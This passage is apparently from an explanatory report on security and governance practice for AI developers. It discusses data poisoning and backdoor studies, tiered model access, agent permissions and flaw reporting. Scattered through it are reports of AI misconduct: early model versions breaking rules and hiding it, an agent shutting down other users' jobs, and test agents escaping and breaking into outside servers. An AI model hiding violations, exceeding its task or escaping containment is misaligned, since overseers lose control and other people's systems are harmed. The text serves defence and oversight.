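Anyone proposing a change gives a reason and lists the records it adds, removes or alters. The owner checks the source, the number of records and a sample, and looks for odd shifts, such as a jump in one employer's hiring rate. After approval, a program computes a cryptographic hash of the new version, the same kind of fingerprint Firm A uses for its weights. The firm stores the hash where the data engineers can't edit it, because anyone who could change both the data and the hash could hide the change. The NSA also recommends that whoever makes a revision sign it digitally,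 and that the history go into a log that people can add to but not rewrite. A matching hash shows that the data hasn't changed since the owner approved it, but the data may already have been flawed at that point.

The log for each training run records the hash of its dataset, the code version and the base model it started from. Suppose an employer discovers that its export swapped "hired" and "rejected" in 4,000 applications. The log shows that the batch entered the dataset in version 7, that two runs used that version and that one of them produced the model now on sale. Firm A removes the batch, approves version 8 with 496,000 applications and retrains. At the chip speed and price assumed for Firm B, retraining takes about 67 chip-hours and costs $135. Repeating Firm B's pre-training would cost a million times as much, so Firm B has far more reason to find errors before a run.

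Firm A also needs rules for deletion. It might delete the original files 30 days after masking names and contact details, and delete the masked set once it retires the last model trained on it. Deletion must also cover backups and old versions. Applications stored in a log that nobody can rewrite couldn't be deleted, so the log should hold hashes and reasons instead.

The model may still contain traces of the deleted files. The NSA's newer guidance of March 2026 warns that attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. Firm A should therefore mask the applications before training. Masking doesn't make them anonymous, though, because an unusual career can identify a person even without a name.

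### How few poisoned examples it takes

Poisoned data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much poisoned data this takes. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make it write gibberish after a trigger.

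Adding 100 poisoned documents to the training data did not create a working backdoor, but adding 250 did at every model size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If success depends instead on the number of poisoned documents, a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to hide them.

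The team also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same size as Firm A's, to comply with harmful requests when given a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests and scored about as well as an unpoisoned one on standard benchmarks, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor.

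The backdoors in the study were simple, and Firm B's model is about 30 times larger than the largest model tested. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic safety training, but in one experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. That is somewhat reassuring for Firm B, which trains its model for a long time after pre-training, but less so for Firm A, which does no further training after fine-tuning.

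Reading samples of the data would not protect Firm A either. If someone slipped 250 poisoned applications into its 500,000, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have a 61% chance of seeing none of them. The reviewer would have to read about 6,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and might not recognise it.

Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can even strengthen the poison's effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model instructed to answer in German had written the lists, and every prompt mentioned a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned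 Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect. In a test with a harmful trait, mixing in clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers when the trigger was present from 6.7% to 15.7%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that ordinary lists without the name help the model link the odd behaviour to the name rather than to the task, which poisoned lists alone can't do. The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data. When the team replaced the ordinary number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. The language models were small, and the researchers built the poisoned datasets themselves.

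Even so, Firm A should test the model trained on the final mixture, rather than test each employer's batch separately and assume that the mixture is safe. Clarke and colleagues also propose removing features that identify a source before the data is mixed, though they haven't tested this. Firm A can do this with little effort by converting all 40 employers' forms to one layout and keeping the employer's name only in the provenance record, which is never given to the model.

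### Why write access matters more than screening

Many developers screen training data for harmful content. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass such screening and still make a model misaligned. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly, even without an attacker. For two unwanted behaviours, they found small sets of prompts for which having a different model write the answers removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not. Firm B should therefore record which model wrote each synthetic example.

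Screening is still worth doing because it catches clumsy attacks and honest mistakes. But a developer should rely more on limiting who can add or change data, and on knowing where each item came from so that it can remove everything from a bad source. At Firm A, outsiders already write much of the text, since applicants write their own CVs. But applicants can't enter the hiring outcome, so the firm should guard that field most closely.

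Firm B can't vet 40 trillion tokens by hand. It can hash web data on collection to detect later changes, and concentrate human review on the much smaller post-training sets. RAND also suggests watching the training loss for anomalies. This may reveal crude tampering, but 250 documents of the length used in the 2025 study would amount to about one token in 95 million, far too few to noticeably change the average loss.

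### Legal duties and official guidance

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers data governance for high-risk systems, and Firm A must comply with it from 2 December 2027. The firm's practices must cover where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, and how the firm labelled and cleaned the data. Firm A must also look for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If 36 of the 40 employers are German banks, the data probably doesn't represent nurses in Portugal. Accurate data can also be unfair, because "hired" records past recruiters' decisions, including any prejudiced ones.

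Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoning of training data and pre-trained components, such as Firm A's base model. The NSA advises caution with any model whose maker won't certify that its training data contained no known compromised material. The maker of a free model may not offer this certification, and it wouldn't cover undiscovered poisoning anyway. Firm A can at least compare the hash of its download with the one the maker published, then run its own tests.

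EU data-protection law already applies to Firm A. Employers collected the applications to fill jobs, so the firm needs a legal basis for using them to train a product, and the new purpose normally has to be compatible with the original one. The firm may keep only the data it needs, for only as long as it needs it, and its security must match the risk. If the records leak, it may have only a short time to notify the authorities. Firm B's provenance records help it meet other legal duties. As the provider of a general-purpose model, Firm B must publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

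The NSA wrote its 2025 guidance mainly for organisations that use AI. In March 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) worked with the NSA and agencies from six other countries to expand its guidance on AI supply chains. The expanded guidance also addresses developers and treats training data as one of six components that can introduce vulnerabilities, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*.

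### Training code

Anyone who can change the training code can get around the controls on data, so code changes need a second reviewer too. Changes to test sets also need one, because someone who alters a test can make a bad model pass.

Training code also depends on packages written by outsiders. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even amateurs could exploit this dependence. The RAND team recommends auditing outside packages, specifying their exact versions and copying unfamiliar code only into a separate environment. It also cites an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, a code-sharing site, contain an unprotected password or key. At that rate, 10,000 changes a month at Firm B would include 55 that contain one, so the firm should scan every change automatically.

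### Research findings

Firm B can keep its model weights on a few servers, but its researchers need its findings to do their work. Even the most valuable findings may be easy to steal. For example, the attention mechanism behind modern language models is simple enough to leak in a casual conversation.

Stolen weights give a thief a single model, while a stolen research finding, such as a better training method, can improve every model he builds afterwards, provided he has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

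Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal findings, including six that RAND's work on weights did not cover, such as getting an employee to reveal them in conversation. They propose five levels of protection, each adding to the one below, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the security levels for weights.

| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
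| 1 | Intrusion detection, monitoring of key computers | Minimal |
| 2 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it, encrypted devices, exit procedures for leavers | Minimal |
| 3 | Formal compartments with access lists, sensitivity labels, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour | Noticeable |
| 4 | Encryption between compartments, networks with no outside connection, review of publications, travel rules | Changes how the organisation works |
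| 5 | Nobody in more than one top compartment, no remote work on findings, government-style vetting, on-site living quarters | Severe |

Compartments are central to the scheme, but it is easy to underestimate how much they hinder collaboration. Suppose Firm B divides 400 researchers into five sealed groups of 80. One dishonest researcher can then expose about a fifth of the firm's findings instead of all of them. But the number of pairs of colleagues who can talk freely also falls by about 80%, from 79,800 to 15,800. Most of those pairs would never have needed to talk, but some good ideas come from combining work in different areas. Reviews of publications and limits on travel also make it harder for scientists outside the firm to check or build on its work.

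The experts mostly agreed that strong protection was necessary and expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth it. Only one of the 20 listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the study is better evidence about how thieves work than about how much these rules would slow researchers.

The RAND team takes no position on which findings a company should publish. That decision depends largely on how long a finding would stay exclusive, because rivals may discover some within weeks. Firm B could reserve level 3 for the few methods that rivals are unlikely to find soon or that would make dangerous capabilities easier to build, and publish most of its safety research. Levels 4 and 5, like SL5 for weights, require starting early on buildings and staff vetting.

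Compartments can also fail when nobody is trying to steal information. For example, an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show one group's methods to another. At level 4, the RAND team would ban assistants that run on outside servers, but an in-house assistant still needs the same access limits as the person using it.

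## Deciding who and what may use the model

Most people who use Firm B's model send it text and read the reply, and never access its weights, training data or code. The firm can withdraw this access in seconds, but until it does, the user can use any of the model's capabilities. Firm B therefore needs rules for its own staff, for customers and testers outside the firm, and for AI agents that work on its behalf.

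### Staff use it first

Staff have to use a new model before anyone else to finish and test it. They also want to, since a model that writes better code speeds up work on the next one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. Early versions often have fewer safeguards than customer versions because the developer is still training the model and building its filters. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful only" version with no safeguards, which testers can use to see what the model might do for someone who had removed them.

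Anthropic used to let staff work with a new version as soon as the results of tests run during training looked acceptable. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review, in which a small group ran about a dozen quick checks while Anthropic kept the model out of tools that let it act on company computers. The model passed, but a few dozen significant incidents followed in internal use, nearly all with early versions. Anthropic acknowledges that it had not known how risky those versions were. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in monitored use after the review.

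A one-day review was unlikely to catch rare failures. Early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a review of 10,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of including at least one case, and it would need about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance. The review is still worth copying because it can stop a model that misbehaves often, but Firm B also has to keep monitoring afterwards.

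The firm ties each grant of internal access to an approved purpose, a named owner and an end date. Permission to write code with the model doesn't include permission to connect it to the payroll system. The firm logs every session and stores the logs where neither the user nor the model can edit them. These logs will also help with the written reports on internal use that some laws require. If staff run 20,000 sessions a day and an automated monitor flags 1% of them, reviewing each flagged session for five minutes takes about 17 hours a day, or roughly two full-time reviewers.

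The version without safeguards needs a separate permission. Firm B could borrow the rules Anthropic sets for outside security teams in its *Cyber Verification Program*. The program caps the number of users at its two most permissive levels of access. If a customer using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the cap, all the customer's workspaces lose that access until the number falls. Firm B might give 25 named testers access for 30 days at a time, in a dedicated workspace.

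### Choosing who outside the firm gets access

| Type of release | Who can use the model | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone who downloads the weights | Anyone can study, adapt and keep it | The developer can't monitor, correct or withdraw it |
| General access with filters | Anyone with an account | Wide use that the developer can still stop | Filters block some harmless work and miss some misuse |
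| Identity-checked access | Applicants who meet set criteria | Legitimate sensitive work meets fewer blocks | Delay, paperwork and stored identity documents |
| Selected organisations | Those the developer picks | Few users to watch, and a head start for defenders | The developer decides who gets the best protection |

Firm A's business depends on the open release of its base model. Because the firm holds its own copy, no supplier can switch the model off. Firm B's model significantly helps novices with biological weapons, so the firm has a reason not to publish it, because it could not take back the copies other people had made.

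Firm B can combine the other types of release by offering one model to different people on different terms, as Anthropic did in 2026.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and decided against a general release. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, it instead gave eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, access to the model, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

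Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June. That figure counts discoveries, and each flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it. Still, the partners had nine weeks to look for flaws before Anthropic offered any model of this class to the public.

Defenders outside the programme had no such help. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new centre of power, with AI companies helping to decide which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI had made a similar objection a week after Glasswing began, writing in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams through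 identity checks, but first released its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a limited group of vetted users. OpenAI's objection is strongest when rivals already offer similar capabilities, because restricting one model then does little to hold back attackers.

On 9 June Anthropic released the same model under two names. It gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for misuse. When the classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model answers instead and the user is told.

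The public got a much stronger model for most purposes, but the filters also caught legitimate work. Fable 5 initially passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model. Anthropic put the share of sessions affected at under 5%, which can still be a lot of people. If Firm B has a million sessions a day and its filters trigger in 4% of them, they interrupt 40,000 sessions. Even if 200 of those involve real attackers, the filters still interrupt 39,800 sessions with no attacker involved.

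Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to detect misuse, which is a drawback for customers with confidential data. Testers in a public bounty programme found no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

### Checking identities

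Since then the two companies' approaches have moved closer together. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access for security work with three:

| Tier | Typical work | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks to test a system | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None; reviewed with the US government |

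Individuals can apply only for the first of Anthropic's access tiers and must show a government photo ID. Organisations must also give their registration details, and those applying for the higher tiers need evidence such as testing credentials or past reports. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, only vetted security teams and life scientists can use that model. Approved security teams work with fewer safeguards, but some remain, and Anthropic bans some activities, such as extortion, in every tier. OpenAI has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and individuals need a physical security key. Its GPT-6 Cyber model requires separate approval and accepts connections only from listed internet addresses.

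A passport confirms a user's identity but gives little indication of their intentions. A criminal can also take over a verified account, although the physical key reduces this risk. Verification can also fail. OpenAI had to remove some users from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process. Firm B should therefore keep monitoring verified users and be able to withdraw their access quickly.

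A developer can also sell the results without giving customers direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) announced that Mythos 5 would scan business customers' own code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers can't prompt the model during the scan, so they can't ask it to write an attack. This suits routine work, but a researcher with an unusual question still needs direct access.

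Outside testers need different access from customers. They need a version with safeguards off to measure what the model can do, and the release version to find out whether the safeguards work. Firm B should provide both through separate accounts that expire when the test ends. It should also agree with the testers in advance on who may read their prompts, since a government team may not want to share its methods.

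### The export-control order of June 2026

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

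Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that customers in the cybersecurity and technology industries were frustrated. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws despite its filters and, in one case, show how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but it is specific enough for others to check. The government's reasoning is harder to judge because the government had not published the order, as Just Security's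 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* noted at the time.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and public access returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted ordinary coding more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

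A nationality rule was a poor match for this problem, because an American criminal could have used the same technique. The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown says the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and had said in earlier opinions that remote use of software was not an export. Firm B can't assume this was a one-off, because Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

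Nationality is hard to establish online. An internet address suggests where a user is, and a billing address shows where a card is registered, but neither shows citizenship. Passport checks are more reliable but slow. If Firm B checked a million users and 2% of cases needed ten minutes of manual review, the work would take about 3,300 hours, or a month for 21 people. The firm would also hold a million identity records that thieves would want. Even a foreign passport may not show that a user is a foreign person under US export rules, which generally don't count permanent residents as foreign persons.

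Business accounts are harder still, because the developer may see only one key for a company with thousands of employees, and only the employer knows who they are. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises both developers and customers to evaluate whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

Checking everyone in advance would be excessive for Firm B. It should know which of its staff and approved organisations such an order would affect, and be able to switch off access by model, customer group and country. It should also keep an older model ready for customers who lose the new one. In June, the first outsiders to regain access were a short list of known organisations, which a government can approve much more easily than millions of strangers.

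### Permissions for AI agents

Suppose Firm B uses an AI agent to run tests overnight. It gives each agent its own identity, recorded with its task, its model version and the person responsible. Letting the agent use the login of the engineer who started it would be easier, but then nobody could tell from the logs whether the engineer or the agent had deleted a file, and the agent could reach everything the engineer can. Least privilege applies to agents too, and neither an agent nor any further agents it starts can have more access than the person responsible.

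An agent's credentials should also expire quickly. Anthropic makes customers in its Defense tier replace the keys their programs use at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys from them. Someone who steals a seven-day key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, compared with 30 minutes for a key that lasts an hour.

The network should let the agent reach only the machines on a short list, in this case the test server and the place where it stores results. This limit holds even if the agent misunderstands its instructions.

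Finally, a person should approve actions that are consequential or hard to reverse. When asked to stop one test job, an early version of Mythos Preview shut down every user's similar jobs. Anthropic advised partners against using the model where a reckless action could do lasting harm. Anthropic's code-scanning product also requires a person to approve every fix it suggests. Firm B might require approval before an agent deletes data, sends anything outside the firm, spends more than $1,000, or changes permissions or training data. The reviewer should see the exact action as well as the agent's description of it.

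The list of actions that need approval has to stay short. If 300 agents each take 40 actions a day and 1% of those actions need approval, reviewers have 120 decisions to make, which takes six hours at three minutes each. If 20% need approval, the firm needs 15 full-time reviewers, who will soon be tempted to approve requests without reading them. Firm A can manage with one rule: an agent may propose a change to the ranking code, but only a person may release it.

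## Taking in reports from staff, users and outside researchers

Logs and approval rules catch only the problems a developer has thought to look for, and other people may notice the rest first. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

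Some people inside OpenAI had seen signs much earlier. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) cites a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. If that account is right, the warnings reached executives who had a launch date to meet. Besides an address for reports, a developer therefore needs somebody who can stop a test and isn't responsible for the launch.

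### An entry point for each group

The two firms could set up their intake like this:

| Who reports | Firm A | Firm B | A person replies within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A manager outside the product team | Anonymous mailbox, or a named safety officer | One working day |
| Users | Support address inside the product | A "report" button beside each answer | Two working days |
| People the system affects | Web form for job applicants | Public web form | Two working days |
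| Outside researchers | Security address | Disclosure page and bounty programme | One working day |
| Other companies and authorities | Phone number | Phone line staffed day and night | One hour |

Firm A could easily forget the applicants. They never see its product, only a rejection from an employer, so the firm should require employers to link to the form in their job advertisements.

Reports from every channel go into one register, where each gets a number, an arrival time and a single owner. The arrival time matters because some legal deadlines run from the day the firm discovers an incident. The person who made the report receives its number and, later, the decision with a reason, and may ask once for someone else to review it.

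*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems and consulted 49 experts, found that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, which confuses even experienced researchers. A report can also get lost after it arrives. Firm B's security team might close a report about dangerous biology answers because nobody had broken into a computer, and the safety team would never hear of it. Each team should assign one person to a joint daily review of new reports, and neither team should close a report as out of scope until the other has accepted or rejected it.

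The forms in the survey had between 7 and 53 fields. Long forms put reporters off, and short ones leave out what engineers need. Longpre and colleagues built an open-source form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. It starts with three questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could somebody with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The answers determine which questions come next. If the reporter answers "yes" to the last one, the form directs them to the proper authorities without accepting an upload, because even holding such material as evidence can be a crime. Firm B should also ask for the model version, how the reporter accessed the model, the country, and whether the reporter has published the flaw or plans to. Only two of the surveyed forms included a question about publication, though the people who sort reports called it critical.

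If one in a thousand of Firm B's million daily sessions leads to a report, the firm receives 1,000 reports a day. Software can group the duplicates, but if 80 reports a day still need a person for 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes 20 hours, or two and a half full-time staff.

### Rating severity

| Level | What the report describes | First action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Death or serious injury, stolen weights, or an agent outside its limits | Call the incident lead at once and stop the model or agent |
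| 2. High | Serious harm to health, rights or livelihoods, or a repeatable way around a major safeguard | Decide within 24 hours whether to restrict the model |
| 3. Medium | Limited, reversible harm, or a flaw that needs unusual conditions | Plan a fix within ten working days |
| 4. Low | Errors with no foreseeable harm | Review monthly for patterns |

Staff should rate each report by the worst outcome that is plausible given the evidence. They can lower the rating later if they record why.

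An employer tells Firm A that 300 of its last 900 applicants were over fifty, but only 4 of the tool's top 60 were. If age made no difference, about 20 would have been. There may be an innocent explanation, such as different qualifications, but people could be missing out on jobs while the firm investigates. The report is level 2, although a busy support desk might file it as a complaint about ranking quality.

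A researcher sends Firm B a prompt that gets past its biology filter in 3 of 40 attempts. This is also level 2. If the attempts are independent, an engineer who tries the prompt five times has a 68% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. An attacker who tries 40 times has a 96% chance of getting through at least once.

Finally, a Firm B engineer notices that a test agent has posted on a message board it shouldn't be able to reach. This near-miss belongs at level 1 until somebody shows that the agent is still contained, although a scale based on past damage would put it at the bottom because nobody has been harmed. Once the firm confirms an incident, it follows its response plan.

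### Protection for staff

Staff will report a problem only if they think it's safe to do so. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, or punish them for doing so.

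The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the state's frontier-AI rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If the employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

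All frontier developers must tell covered employees about these rights. Large ones must also:

- run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously
- update the reporter every month on the investigation and any action taken
- share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses

Firm B needs this channel by 1 January 2027, when it becomes a large developer. It could give each reporter a random code that opens a private mailbox, so that it can send them updates without knowing who they are. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to work out who wrote a report. Firm B should therefore open the channel to all 1,200 employees, because an anonymous report would be much harder to trace than if only 30 people could use it.

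Critics say California's AI law protects too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. A California Assembly committee analysis noted that recent amendments were printed only "late last week", so some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objected that the law excludes contractors, outside auditors and employees in other roles, and that its threshold for harm is too high.

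According to LawAI's analysis, an older state law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, including a violation of SB 53, to the government or to a manager. An accountant who finds that Firm B hid a critical safety incident is therefore protected if she reports it, even though managing such risks isn't her job. But if she learns of a dangerous plan that breaks no law, she probably has no protection under either statute. Contractors, whom developers often use to test models, generally have no protection in either case. The critics are right about lawful dangers and about contractors, but employees who report lawbreaking are better protected than the definition of "covered employee" suggests.

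State enforcement is also weak. According to LawAI, the state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, so a lawsuit by the employee is a greater threat to a large laboratory.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers for violating its rules on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers feared the dismissals would discourage others from speaking up. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

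OpenAI has not said what the researchers shared, and outsiders can't tell who is right. The opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch and two co-authors, 2026) therefore goes too far in treating the firings as proof that voluntary oversight doesn't work. Even if the researchers are right, SB 53 might not protect them, because METR is neither a public authority nor a colleague. Before an outside investigation starts, Firm B can reduce the risk of such a dispute by writing down what its staff may share and who approves exceptions.

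People at AI companies feared retaliation before this case. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which later backed down. A federal bill would protect contractors as well as employees and set no minimum number of deaths for a report to qualify, but it had not become law by August 2026.

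European protection is broader. Article 87 of the AI Act is due to extend the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants, and protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Firm B's staff can already report breaches of its duties as a model provider. At Firm A, most of the high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027, so an employee who reports missing bias tests today may not be reporting a breach of the Act. But the directive already covers a report that the firm is misusing applicants' data.

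### Researchers outside the firm

Software companies have long dealt with outsiders' findings through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher tells the maker privately, the maker fixes the flaw, and they agree on a date to publish, often about 90 days after the report. If a flaw affects several makers' products, a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can manage the process. Some companies also run bug bounties, which pay for valid reports.

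Flaws in a model's behaviour don't fit this process well. A software bug usually appears every time somebody repeats the same steps, and a patch removes it. Firm B's biology flaw appears in 7.5% of attempts, and the firm can't fix it by correcting a line of code. It can retrain the model or add a filter, but either may affect harmless answers. Afterwards it can only estimate how often the prompt still works. If 300 new attempts all fail, the firm can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. But at a rate of 1%, an attacker who made 300 attempts would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so the firm should also limit repeated attempts.

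The same prompt may also work on other developers' models. If Firm B fixes its model and the researcher then publishes the prompt, readers can use it against rivals that haven't heard about it. The firm and the researcher could publish the general method first and hold back the exact wording until other developers have had time to respond.

An outside researcher who finds a flaw usually has to contact each developer separately. Longpre and colleagues call AI flaw reporting "decades behind" software flaw reporting. Their system, FLARE-AI, can send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. It builds on a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for better ways for outsiders to disclose flaws. Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on flaws they had already found, but the team has not yet measured whether it increases reporting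 or speeds up fixes.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that let organisations subscribe to tags such as "Llama 3.3". Firm A could subscribe to its base model's tag and learn of flaws that its tuned version may have inherited. The base model's maker can't patch the copy on Firm A's servers, so the firm has to test and replace that copy itself.

Bounties often exclude the most worrying behaviour. The Anthropic, Google and OpenAI bounty forms in the 2026 survey accepted vulnerabilities, and Google's programme covered only three of its four categories of prompt attack. Firm B should define the flaws it pays for by the model's behaviour, for example "gets past the biology filter in at least 5 of 100 attempts".

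Researchers also need a safe harbour, a written promise that the firm won't sue them or close their accounts for good-faith testing within set rules. Without one, Firm B's misuse detection may ban the researcher who found the biology flaw, because 40 attempts to get past a filter look like an attack. A ban would also stop him from checking the fix. Firm B could register research accounts and have a person review any alert before suspending a registered account. It should accept reports from banned users too, and answer appeals within two working days.

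Attackers will claim to be researchers, so protection has to depend on what people do. To qualify, people must report promptly, stop if they reach other people's data, and collect no more dangerous detail than they need to prove the flaw. Requiring an account also conflicts with anonymous reporting, which only 3 of the 12 surveyed systems allowed, so Firm B should let people report without one. Firm B's promise of protection can't bind prosecutors or other companies.

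Firm A can skip the bounty but should still offer a safe harbour. Researchers who suspect age bias will want to submit pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's age. The firm can give them a test copy of the tool so that invented candidates don't appear on a real employer's shortlist.

### Sharing with other developers

A developer can also learn of a flaw from its rivals. In March 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, signed an agreement to exchange information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three categories:

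| Category | Example for Firm B |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | The prompt that gets past its biology filter |
| Threats | Signs of a group trying to steal model weights |
| Capabilities of concern | Tests showing that a model gives real help with biological weapons |

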